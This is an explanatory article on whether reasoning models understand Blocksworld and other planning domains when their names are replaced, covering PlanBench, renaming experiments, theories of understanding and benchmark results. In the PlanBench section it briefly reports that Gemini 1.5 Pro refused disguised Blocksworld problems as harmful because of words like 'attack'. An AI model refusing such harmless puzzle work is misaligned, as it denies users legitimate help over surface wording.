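# Do reasoning models understand the planning domains they solve under disguised names?

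## Planning problems, replaced names and the question they raise

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions to get from a starting situation to a desired one. Routing parcels between cities and rearranging a pile of blocks are both planning problems. Researchers write such problems in a formal notation, which lets one program look for a solution and another check it. Since 2022 they have also tested language models on these problems. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text.

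That text contains much about blocks and parcels, so a model might produce a good plan by imitating similar passages rather than working from the rules it is given. To tell which the model is doing, experimenters replace the meaningful names in a problem with unrelated words or random characters and keep every rule the same. The first language models tested on these disguised problems failed nearly all of them. Some recent models, trained to reason at length before answering, solve a large share. It is still unclear how far that success reflects an understanding of the rules.

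### Blocksworld and its rules

The usual test case is Blocksworld, a toy world with blocks, a table and one hand that can hold one block at a time. Five kinds of fact describe it completely: a block is on the table, a block is on another block, a block is clear (nothing is on it and the hand is not holding it), the hand is holding a block, and the hand is empty. A state is the full list of facts true at one moment, and anything not listed counts as false.

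Four actions change the state. Each has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the hand can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X clear, X on table, hand empty | holding X | X clear, X on table, hand empty |
| Put down X | holding X | X clear, X on table, hand empty | holding X |
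| Stack X on Y | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X on Y, X clear, hand empty | holding X, Y clear | X on Y, X clear, hand empty |

The domain consists of the kinds of fact and the actions. A problem adds particular blocks, a starting state and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state where the goal holds. Each action's preconditions must be met when the action is taken.

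Planning researchers write all this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, set out for a planning competition held that year. Here is the rule for picking up a block:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?x) (clear ?x))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (handempty)) (not (ontable ?x)) (not (clear ?x))))
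```

The symbol ?x is a variable, so one rule covers every block. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a widely used collection of planning tests for language models, gives the standard definitions behind the notation. An action a can run in a state s only if all its preconditions are among the facts of s, written prec(a) ⊆ s. The next state is s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a), which removes the facts that the action makes false and adds the ones it makes true.

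### One plan in two vocabularies

In a problem with three blocks, C sits on A, A and B stand on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The hand cannot begin by picking up A, because A is not clear. It can unstack C and then put it on B or on the table. Stacking C on B is legal, but it covers the block that A has to go on, so the shortest plan by that route takes six actions in total. If C goes on the table, the shortest plan takes four.

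For the disguised version, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, used a vocabulary that has since become standard under the name Mystery Blocksworld. Pick up becomes "attack", put down "succumb", stack "overcome" and unstack "feast". Among the facts, "province" replaces clear, "planet" replaces on the table, "harmony" means that the hand is empty, "pain" that it is holding something, and "craves" that one block is on another. The rule for picking up a block then looks like this:

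```
(:action attack
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (harmony) (planet ?x) (province ?x))
  :effect (and (pain ?x)
               (not (harmony)) (not (planet ?x)) (not (province ?x))))
```

And here is the whole plan, with the state after each step, in both vocabularies:

| Step | State in Blocksworld | Step, renamed | State in Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | C on A; A, B on table; B, C clear; hand empty | Start | c craves a; planet a, b; province b, c; harmony |
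| Unstack C from A | holding C; A, B on table; A, B clear | Feast c from a | pain c; planet a, b; province a, b |
| Put down C | A, B, C on table; A, B, C clear; hand empty | Succumb c | planet a, b, c; province a, b, c; harmony |
| Pick up A | holding A; B, C on table; B, C clear | Attack a | pain a; planet b, c; province b, c |
| Stack A on B | A on B; B, C on table; A, C clear; hand empty | Overcome a from b | a craves b; planet b, c; province a, c; harmony |

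A reader who covers the left half of the table will find the right half surprisingly hard to follow, though it is no more complicated than the left.

### Why the names make no difference to a planner

A conventional planner is a search program. It starts from the initial state, finds the actions whose preconditions hold, computes the states they lead to, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. It uses names only to test whether two symbols are the same.

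Let r be a renaming that replaces each name throughout with a different new one. If action a turns state s into s′, then the renamed action r(a) turns r(s) into r(s′), because the names of facts don't affect how actions add or delete them. Renaming every action in a plan for the original problem therefore gives a plan of the same length for the renamed problem, and reversing the renaming does the same in the other direction. The shortest plans for the two problems are thus equally long. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) uses this length as its measure of structural difficulty.

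Search takes more computation as problems grow. Three blocks allow 22 states, five allow 866, and ten allow more than 100 million. To limit the search, planners estimate which states are nearer the goal. A common method is to assume that actions never make any fact false and estimate how much work would then remain. This estimate, too, is derived from the rules alone.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found this in practice in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, when they ran Fast Downward, a widely used planner, on 600 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names, with the Mystery names and with random strings. It solved all 600 with each set of names, in the same average time of 0.265 seconds.

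So if a language model does worse on the renamed version, the structure of the problem cannot be the cause. Debnath and colleagues conclude that the cause must be how easily the model can interpret the symbols. That is right if "interpret" is taken broadly, because renaming usually changes a name's length and familiarity as well as its meaning.

### How a program checks a plan

Most of the studies use a program called VAL to check plans. It runs a proposed plan from the starting state, one action at a time. If an action's precondition isn't met, VAL reports the step and the missing fact. In the example above, if a plan began by picking up A, VAL would report step one and "A is clear" as the missing fact. If every action runs but the final state doesn't meet the whole goal, VAL lists the unmet parts.

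The checker does not compare the plan with a reference answer, so a roundabout plan passes. Valmeekam and colleagues give an example in which the goal was to put an orange block on a red one. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, needlessly moved the red block to the table first, and its plan counted as a success even though it used six actions where four would do.

Language models often write their plans in English, so a separate program has to translate each line into PDDL for the checker, which adds some noise to the results. PlanBench counts an answer as wrong if this program cannot convert it.

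### From the 1998 competition to PlanBench

Replacing names is a older practice than language models. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gathered the test problems for the first international planning competition, held in Pittsburgh in June 1998, and wrote some himself. *AIPS Competitions*, an account of the 1998 and 2000 contests, says his Mystery domain had "semantically useless names" for its objects and actions. The 1998 contest had two such domains, listed as Mystery and Mprime on ICAPS's official results page, *The 1st International Planning Competition, 1998*. Both were disguised logistics problems, which involve moving packages.

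Five planners took part, and their makers had two or three days to tune them on the first round's problems. A planner was supposed to work on any domain from the rules alone, but a programmer who recognised a logistics problem could have built in tricks for logistics. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, McDermott introduced the disguise to check that no planner depended on such tricks. With language models, the worry is now about what a model might have absorbed from its training text.

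PlanBench brought the method to language models. A first version appeared in 2022 and a much larger one in 2023, with about 26,250 prompts built on 600 Blocksworld problems and 285 logistics problems. The Blocksworld problems are small, with three to five blocks and shortest plans of 2 to 16 steps. Only two of PlanBench's eight kinds of test simply ask for a plan (in one case, the lowest-cost plan). The other six test whether a model can check a given plan, work out the state after a series of actions, make a new plan when something unexpected has happened, cope with a goal stated differently, reuse part of an earlier plan, and extend a repeated pattern to a new case. In later years, though, Valmeekam and colleagues tested new models mainly on finding plans for the 600 Blocksworld problems, and people usually quote those scores.

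PlanBench supplies its renamed domains in two forms. Misleading names are real words with unrelated meanings, like "feast" and "attack". Random-string names have no meaning; in one version, picking up a block is "1jpkithdyjmlikck". A model has to set aside the associations of misleading names, which can be strong. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave the Mystery problems to Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, it refused to answer on the ground that doing so would be harmful. Random strings avoid this problem, but they are long and easy to confuse with one another. The Mystery vocabulary has also been public for years, and newer models may have been trained on it, so the same researchers generated new random names for their 2024 tests.

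The English prompts for ordinary and Mystery Blocksworld differ in more than their names, which complicates comparisons between them. The ordinary prompt leaves some effects for the reader to infer. For example, it never states that unstacking a block leaves the one beneath it clear, which follows from the definition of "clear". The Mystery prompt lists every precondition and effect, since nobody could infer them from "province" and "pain". Comparisons in PDDL do not have this problem because the two versions differ only in their names.

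### Reasoning models

The language models that researchers tested up to 2024 had learned to predict text, and their makers had then adjusted them using people's ratings of their answers. Such a model starts answering immediately, and the time it takes depends on how much it writes, not on how hard the problem is. An experimenter can ask it to write out its steps (called chain-of-thought prompting), but its training has not specifically rewarded steps that lead to a right answer.

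A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The training is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and becomes more likely to produce attempts like the ones that were rewarded, typically those with a correct result. On a planning problem, the model can use the trace to write down a state, try an action, find that it leads nowhere and go back.

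OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first reasoning model tested on PlanBench. OpenAI hid its traces and disclosed little about its training, so Valmeekam and colleagues could only guess how it worked. They guessed that OpenAI had added a phase of reinforcement learning and some procedure that adapts the amount of reasoning to each problem. They had long described ordinary language models as approximate retrievers, and they called o1 an approximate reasoner. When given no worked example, o1-preview spent an average of about 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld problem, 83 on the same problem in Mystery words and 111 when the names were random strings, even though the names are irrelevant to the problem.

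The extra work helps somewhat. GPT-4 solved one of the 600 Mystery problems without a worked example, and o1-preview solved about half. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) later found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of 360 much larger problems from eight domains, with every name replaced by a random string.

A score like that, which counts correct plans, is a poor guide to how well the model understands the domain. Two GPT-4 failures printed by Valmeekam and colleagues show why. They are single cases from an older model, so they only illustrate the point.

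In one example, the prompt gave GPT-4 a problem in Mystery words and asked it to write out the state before each action and justify the action. GPT-4 chose to attack object d and correctly listed the preconditions of "attack" (planet d, province d and harmony). It then declared them satisfied, although the state it had just written did not include "planet d", so its plan was wrong. In Blocksworld terms, it tried to pick up a block from the table when that block was on top of another block.

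In the other case, the prompt was in PDDL and contained a solved example with the pattern feast, succumb, attack, overcome. GPT-4 answered a new problem with the same four actions in the same order, but failed because it moved the wrong block out of the way. It made the same mistake on the version with ordinary names. If the new problem had been laid out like the example, that pattern would have reached the goal and passed VAL, whether GPT-4 had worked from the rules or just copied the example's pattern.

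A model can therefore describe a domain well but plan badly in it, or produce correct plans with a poor grasp of the rules, and a single score for correct plans is not enough to identify either case. When a reasoning model solves a problem about feasting and succumbing, does it understand what those actions require and change well enough to use that knowledge, and what evidence besides the plan could show this?

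## What understanding a domain could mean, and how it can part from planning

Two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a model understands Blocksworld, because they mean different things by "understanding". *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues of what the word could mean for AI systems, illustrates this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who thinks understanding consists in good performance will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who takes performance as only a sign of what goes on inside will prefer EQUATION, because it contains the relation between time and distance. Testing the programs on a time that isn't in the table would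 distinguish them, since LOOK-UP has no entry for it.

A language model that produces Blocksworld plans could be like either program, and both kinds of model could earn the same score on PlanBench's 600 small problems.

### Three accounts of understanding

On the simplest account, understanding a domain means using its rules reliably. A model understands Blocksworld if it chooses only legal actions and gives the right state after each one, whatever happens inside it. Chen, Grimm and colleagues call such accounts ability-based. The evidence is easy to collect because a program can check every answer, but it is hard to say how far the ability extends. A model that handles five blocks may fail with fifty, or with five blocks and one altered rule. Scores also become weaker evidence once developers train models to do well on the test.

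Several philosophers hold that understanding requires grasping what depends on what. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* adapts an example from Duncan Pritchard, in which a fire chief tells a homeowner's young son that faulty wiring burned down their house. The boy can repeat the correct cause, but Pritchard denies that he understands why the house burned down, since he has no idea how bad wiring could start a fire. In a similar case from Alison Hills, someone accepts on authority that eating meat is wrong because of how farm animals suffer, but cannot answer "What about fish?" Hills's *Understanding Why* (2015) treats grasping a reason as a kind of control over it. Someone with this control can explain why the conclusion holds, draw it from the reason, and do the same in similar cases.

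Pritchard and Hills conclude that knowing a cause is not enough for understanding. Grimm replies that a person can know a cause in two ways. The boy may just accept the chief's statement that bad wiring caused the fire, or he may see that with sound wiring the house would still be standing. Grimm counts seeing this as some understanding, and thinks the chief has more because he knows how a bad wire starts a fire. The dispute makes little difference to testing, because both sides would ask the boy what would have happened if things had been different.

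Planning domains suit such questions well because the answers follow from the rules. In the earlier problem, C sits on A, A and B stand on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The shortest plan has four actions. If picking up a block no longer required the block to be clear, the hand could reach the goal in two actions, by picking up A and stacking it on B. The final state would list A as clear with C still on it, which makes no sense for real blocks but follows from the rules as written. If the rules instead lost the put-down action, the problem would have no solution. C could only be in the hand, on A or on B, and in each case it would stop the hand from putting A on B.

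A model that has only memorised the four-step plan has no basis for answering either question. In the Mystery vocabulary, the questions are about an "attack" that doesn't require "province" and a world without "succumb", so familiar facts about blocks help little.

On the remaining account, which Chen, Grimm and colleagues call model-based, understanding a domain requires an internal model whose structure matches the domain's. For Blocksworld, some part of the language model's internal activity would have to represent which block is on which, change as each action changes the state, and influence the choice of the next action. The last condition is needed because few people would credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if their brain encoded it but they kept misapplying it. Correct plans are therefore only indirect evidence of understanding, however many there are. Wrong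 answers are also indirect evidence, as with a route-finding model whose predictions implied streets that could not exist.

Some philosophers also hold that understanding requires the right history, such as real contact with strawberries in order to understand strawberries, or that it requires conscious experience. History is less of a concern for a renamed domain, because the rules in the prompt fully define it. Researchers have no agreed way to measure conscious experience.

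It also matters which system a claim of understanding is about. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) put o1 in a loop with a plan checker, so that the combined system could guarantee that its plans were correct. The checker provided that guarantee, so o1 shouldn't be credited with it.

A reasonable standard for understanding a planning domain is knowing what each action requires and changes, and being able to work out what follows, including when a rule changes. This standard concerns only the rules, so a system can meet it without any idea of what a block is. It may seem too generous, since Fast Downward, the conventional planner, works from whatever rules it receives and would pass easily. But for a domain about feasting and craving, it is hard to see what more there could be to understand.

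### Competence and performance

A system can fail a test even if it has the knowledge being tested. Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. For example, native English speakers occasionally say "swimmed", although they know the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons of people with machines need the same distinction. He gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity but may just have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that floated without support than at supported ones, which suggests that they expected the unsupported objects to fall.

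Someone who thinks a competence is present can blame any failure on some constraint. Firestone proposes removing the suspected constraint and testing again. For example, chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which was much better evidence of a missing competence than his failure to speak.

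A model that understands a renamed domain may still fail on it because the names are long and easy to confuse, its reasoning is limited in length, or the answer format is strict. An experimenter can test for these causes by shortening the names, raising the limit and accepting answers in any form. If the model still tries to "attack" objects that lack "province", which the rules forbid, it is more likely that it doesn't understand the domain.

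### Correct definitions and wrong uses

A model can also succeed at one task without understanding the concept behind it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then failed to produce a rhyme where the scheme needed one. When asked about the result, it correctly answered that the words did not rhyme. They call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only façades.

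Their formal argument is about exams. They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant piece of text, such as a poem offered as a haiku, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so the set of human interpretations is small. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f\* on all of them must be f\*. A person who answers the keystone questions correctly therefore understands the concept. A language model might have an interpretation that no human has, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions wrong.

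To see how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They were wrong roughly 28% of the time when judging whether a given example fitted the concept, which the paper reports as 55% on a scale where guessing scores 100%. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, was somewhat better than average at judging examples and worse than average at editing them.

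Reasoning models looked better on a measure of consistency, in which each model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether it was one. A score of 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.64, DeepSeek-R1 0.04 and OpenAI's o3-mini 0.03. These models are now old, so the argument matters more than the numbers.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues has no human comparison group. Both points are fair. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure this. Cameron Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses "anthropofabulation" for the general error of scoring a machine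 or an animal against an inflated idea of what humans can do. The post is less convincing when it halves all the failure rates to undo the rescaling, because Mancoridis and colleagues describe rescaling only the classification figures in that comparison. They also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition, and success on further questions rose only modestly.

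The formal point would hold even if people did just as badly. How much correct answers prove depends on the ways the test-taker could be wrong, and nobody has a list of those for language models. A person who has solved ten Blocksworld problems almost certainly knows that the hand cannot pick up a covered block, but whether a model knows this has to be tested separately.

A model's understanding of a small planning domain can be tested more thoroughly than its understanding of haikus. Three blocks have 22 possible states and 18 possible actions (three ways to pick up, three to put down, six to stack and six to unstack). Pairing each state with each action gives 396 questions of the form "is this action legal in this state?" A model that answered all of them correctly would have shown that it can apply every precondition for three blocks, and this conclusion would not depend on assuming that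 models make human-like mistakes.

### What a change of names can prove

Renaming experiments rely on the fact that valid plans stay valid when the names change. For a domain D, a problem P in it, a sequence of actions p and a renaming r, the exact statement is:

p is a valid plan for P in D if and only if r(p) is a valid plan for r(P) in r(D).

This holds only if r never gives two names the same replacement. If it did, r(prec(a)) ⊆ r(s) could be true when prec(a) ⊆ s is false, which would make an illegal action legal. Effects could also be wrong. For example, if "province" replaced both "clear" and "on the table", stacking C on B would make B no longer clear, as it should, but also no longer on the table.

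If a model does worse on the renamed version, by more than chance variation, that proves only that something in how it works depends on names. Most people who can add would do worse with Roman numerals, but that wouldn't show that they don't know what addition is. A model might likewise understand exactly what "feast" requires and still mix up the objects, or use up its reasoning budget on translation.

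Disguising names can also improve performance. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models write planning programs and found that the models sometimes did better when meaningless symbols replaced the words. Removing the words is very unlikely to have taught the models more about the rules.

An unchanged score doesn't prove understanding either, because changing the names may not affect bad methods. A program that picks legal actions at random will do equally well, on average, in any vocabulary. So will one that copies the pattern of a worked example and substitutes new objects, as GPT-4 seemed to do with its sequence of feast, succumb, attack, overcome. A model may also recognise the disguised domain, translate it back and recall a familiar method, or its training data may have included the new vocabulary. And if a model solves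 nearly everything or nearly nothing in both versions, the two scores can't differ much.

### Why knowing the rules is not enough

A model could know the rules perfectly and still be unable to plan. Checking a plan is easy because it takes only one pass through the actions. Finding one requires choosing among possible sequences, and their number multiplies with every step. With three legal actions at each point, there are about 43 million sequences of 16 steps.

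Good planners avoid trying most of these, but there is probably a limit to how much clever methods can help. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994), Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. STRIPS is the basic form of planning, in which actions have preconditions and add or delete facts. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

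Planning is this hard because its rules can simulate a computer. Facts can represent the contents of the computer's memory, and actions can represent its steps, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer would output "yes". A fast method for all planning problems would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Researchers know of no such method, and most believe none exists.

Plans can also be very long. A domain with n facts can have up to 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, whose rules a child can learn, moving 20 discs from one peg to another takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

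Bylander's result covers all STRIPS domains together. A single domain can be much easier or just as hard. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, is PSPACE-complete on its own.

Blocksworld is one of the easier planning domains if the plan doesn't have to be the shortest. A solver can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Each block moves at most twice and each move takes two actions, so n blocks never need more than 4n actions. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau proved in 1992 that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. The difficulty comes from blocks that obstruct one another in a circle. Moving one of them to the table breaks the circle, and a well-chosen move may break several circles at once,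 but finding the best set of such moves can take a lot of search.

PlanBench's main test accepts plans that are longer than necessary. A model that can keep track of the blocks can therefore solve all 600 problems without searching, by moving every block to the table and then building the goal stacks. High Blocksworld scores may reflect this well-known method instead of reasoning from the rules, even under new names if the model recognises the domain. Changing a rule would help distinguish the two. If the table had room for only three blocks, the method would fail on many five-block problems, and a solver would have to work out another.

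### How small errors add up

A model that knows the rules and has a good method can still slip while carrying it out. If each step is right with probability q, and errors are independent, then a plan of L steps is entirely right with probability q^L. Even rare slips become serious in long plans:

| Accuracy per step | 16 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 96% | 90% |
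| 99% | 85% | 67% | 37% |
| 97% | 61% | 30% | 5% |

So a solver that gets 99 steps in 100 right will fail most plans of 100 steps, although it would be odd to say that it doesn't know the rules. A small difference in per-step accuracy can also produce a large gap between two sets of scores. If unfamiliar names lowered accuracy from 99% to 97% per step, the success rate on 16-step plans would fall from 85% to 61%.

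The calculation assumes that every error is fatal and that errors are independent, and neither is quite true. A reasoning model can notice a mistake in its trace and go back, and a needless but legal move does no harm if the checker accepts plans that are longer than necessary. Errors may also have a common cause. A model that has misread one precondition will tend to go wrong wherever that precondition matters, whereas random slips should be scattered. The pattern of mistakes is therefore better evidence about understanding than their number.

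Random slips at a constant rate per step also don't explain every failure on long plans. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems with shortest plans of 2 to 16 steps, but only about 24% of those with shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps. Even if all the easier problems had taken two steps, a constant error rate would predict at least 64% success at 40 steps.

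## Renaming experiments: the same problems under different names

### Near-zero scores and the retrieval hypothesis

Early in 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-3 and similar models gave valid plans for only about 3% of Blocksworld problems, even with ordinary names. By September 2024 the same group, led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University, had tested ten newer models on PlanBench's 600 problems. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B solved the most, 376 (63%). When the group put the problems into the Mystery vocabulary, no model reached 5%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which had solved 356 problems with the ordinary names, solved none.

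The group concluded that language models are approximate retrievers. On this hypothesis, a model approaches a planning problem by recalling and adapting text about similar problems, without working out what each action would do. Such a model should get better at ordinary Blocksworld as it trains on more text about blocks, but the improvement shouldn't carry over to a vocabulary that hardly anyone uses. The scores fit this well. In under two years, scores on ordinary Blocksworld rose from about 3% to as much as 63%, while scores on the Mystery version hardly moved.

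These results also fit a less damning explanation. The models had to start their answers immediately, so a model that understood the rules might still have lacked the space to work through them in unfamiliar vocabulary. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), which used models from October 2024, provides some evidence for this. Given solved examples in a misleading vocabulary (16 in most experiments), Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 22.3% of the renamed problems. It was then told to criticise its own plans by looking up each action's preconditions, checking them and writing out the next state. With up to ten rounds of criticism, and a majority vote among five critiques in each round, it solved 37.8%.

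The retrieval hypothesis can account for the 22.3%, because solved examples supply patterns to copy, but the effect of the criticism is harder to explain that way. When a real plan checker replaced Gemini's own verdicts, Gemini solved 37.3%, no more than it had when judging its own plans. So it could check oddly named preconditions well enough for this purpose. Its failures came mostly from not finding a better plan once it knew the last one was wrong. It had far less trouble with this under ordinary names, where the same procedure raised its score from 49.8% to 89.3%.

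### Handing over the translation

A model that can solve ordinary Blocksworld problems should do better on the Mystery version if told what the disguised names mean. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this with GPT-4. They gave it the Mystery rules and a complete dictionary for translating the terms back to Blocksworld. They also suggested that it think in terms of lettered blocks and translate its answer into Mystery terms at the end.

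GPT-4 solved 10% of the problems under disguised names and about 35% under ordinary names. Having to translate therefore made it fail at least roughly seven in ten of the problems it could otherwise solve. The researchers had reasoned that language models translate well, so a model that could chain one operation to another would close most of the gap. They took the result as evidence that GPT-4 could not chain operations in this way.

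That seems right for GPT-4, but it has less bearing on whether GPT-4 understood the rules. To benefit from the dictionary, the model had to translate the state, find a plan and translate every action back in one answer, without training in long reasoning. An experimenter could translate the problem beforehand, but that would turn it into ordinary Blocksworld, where GPT-4 still failed two times in three.

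### The first reasoning model

OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to solve a large share of the renamed problems. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it in late 2024, along with the smaller o1-mini, on the 600 Blocksworld problems and on 200 logistics problems:

| | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
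| Logistics, o1-preview | 94% | not tested | 52% |

In the Mystery vocabulary, o1-preview solved 317 problems. The best earlier model solved 26, and only with a solved example in the prompt. When the names were newly generated random strings, o1-preview found 224 correct plans. This result is more telling because the model can't have found those plans by recalling sentences that contained the strings. It could still have recalled a method, though, if it recognized the domain under the new names.

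The sizes of the drops are less reliable than the finding that o1-preview solved so many problems. When the researchers switched to random strings, they also changed the prompt's format to specify the domain and the problem in full, so the 15-point gap between misleading names and random strings reflects both changes. The effect of the strings alone would be larger than 15 points if the fuller description helped o1-preview, and smaller if the new format lowered its score. Small changes to a prompt can matter this much. When the researchers added one solved example to the Mystery prompt, o1-preview's score fell from 317 to 247.

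The amount of reasoning also seemed to level off, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had limited it. Such a limit would hurt performance most on the renamed problems, where the model needed to reason longest.

In one published answer to a problem that used random strings, o1-preview correctly began with the action that takes one object off another, but then described this action as one that "reverses the relationship" between the two objects. Under the prompt's rules, the action removes the relationship and puts nothing in its place. o1-preview may have applied the rule correctly in its hidden trace and only described it badly afterwards.

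### 360 harder problems

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test than PlanBench, with Blocksworld problems of up to 477 blocks. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that the problems were in a model's training data.

Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL checked the plans. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all the actions, facts and objects.

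For comparison, the researchers ran three conventional planners with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The best, Scorpion Maidu, had won the competition's track for finding good plans without having to prove them the shortest. It solved 234 of the 360 problems with either set of names. The table gives its scores and those of three language models, with the ordinary score before each arrow and the random-string score after it:

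| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 → 31 | 21 → 12 | 19 → 3 | 29 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 44 → 40 | 38 → 33 | 33 → 28 | 23 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 25 → 18 | 10 → 3 | 5 → 0 | 21 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 → 35 | 35 → 28 | 27 → 14 | 45 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 16 → 15 | 14 → 10 | 9 → 5 | 31 |
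| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 → 14 | 15 → 7 | 10 → 0 | 22 |
| Spanner (collecting tools, tightening nuts) | 45 → 44 | 45 → 38 | 38 → 34 | 30 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 → 34 | 27 → 21 | 16 → 9 | 33 |
| Total of 360 | 245 → 231 | 205 → 152 | 157 → 93 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems than the best planner when the problems used ordinary names, but three fewer when random strings replaced those names. The same change reduced the number of problems GPT-5 solved by about a quarter and the number DeepSeek-R1 solved by about two-fifths. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, went from solving 20 problems to solving none.

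The loss depends heavily on the domain. DeepSeek-R1 kept 34 of its 38 successes in Spanner and 28 of 33 in Childsnack, but only 3 of 19 in Blocksworld and none of 10 in Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where plans repeat the same few actions, as in Childsnack and Spanner. A model that has worked out how to serve one child can serve the others in much the same way, and has to decipher the strange names only once. Those two domains account for 84 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 231 successes under random strings. The other 147 came from domains where repetition helps less, so they are better evidence that the model could work with the rules.

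### How much of each drop could be chance

A model that attempts the same set of problems twice will rarely get exactly the same score, so some of these drops could be noise. A rough check treats the two sets of 360 as independent samples. The variance of a score is then np(1 − p), where n is the number of problems and p the share solved, and the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, p is 0.681 with ordinary names and 0.642 with random strings. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(78.3 + 82.8), or about 12.7 problems, and the drop of 14 is only 1.1 standard errors. By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant at about two. Here is the same calculation for all five reasoning models in the study:

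| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Drop | Drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 14 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 30 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 19 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 53 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 64 | 5.1 |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 clearly did worse because of the names. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the totals leave the matter open.

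The two sets are not independent, however, because they contain the same problems in different words. A model is likely to fail a problem with hundreds of blocks in both versions, and such problems add no noise to the difference between the scores. It is therefore better to count only the problems that a model solved in one version but not the other. If it loses b problems under renaming and gains c, the drop in standard errors is (b − c)/√(b + c). For Gemini 3.1 Pro, b − c is 14, which is a small drop even if it is real. The scores by domain show that the result changed on at least 22 problems, since the model gained at least 4 in Transport and lost at least 18 elsewhere. The drop would be 3.0 standard errors if exactly 22 changed, 1.4 if 100 did, and about 2, the usual threshold for significance, if 50 did. The results for individual problems would give the actual number.

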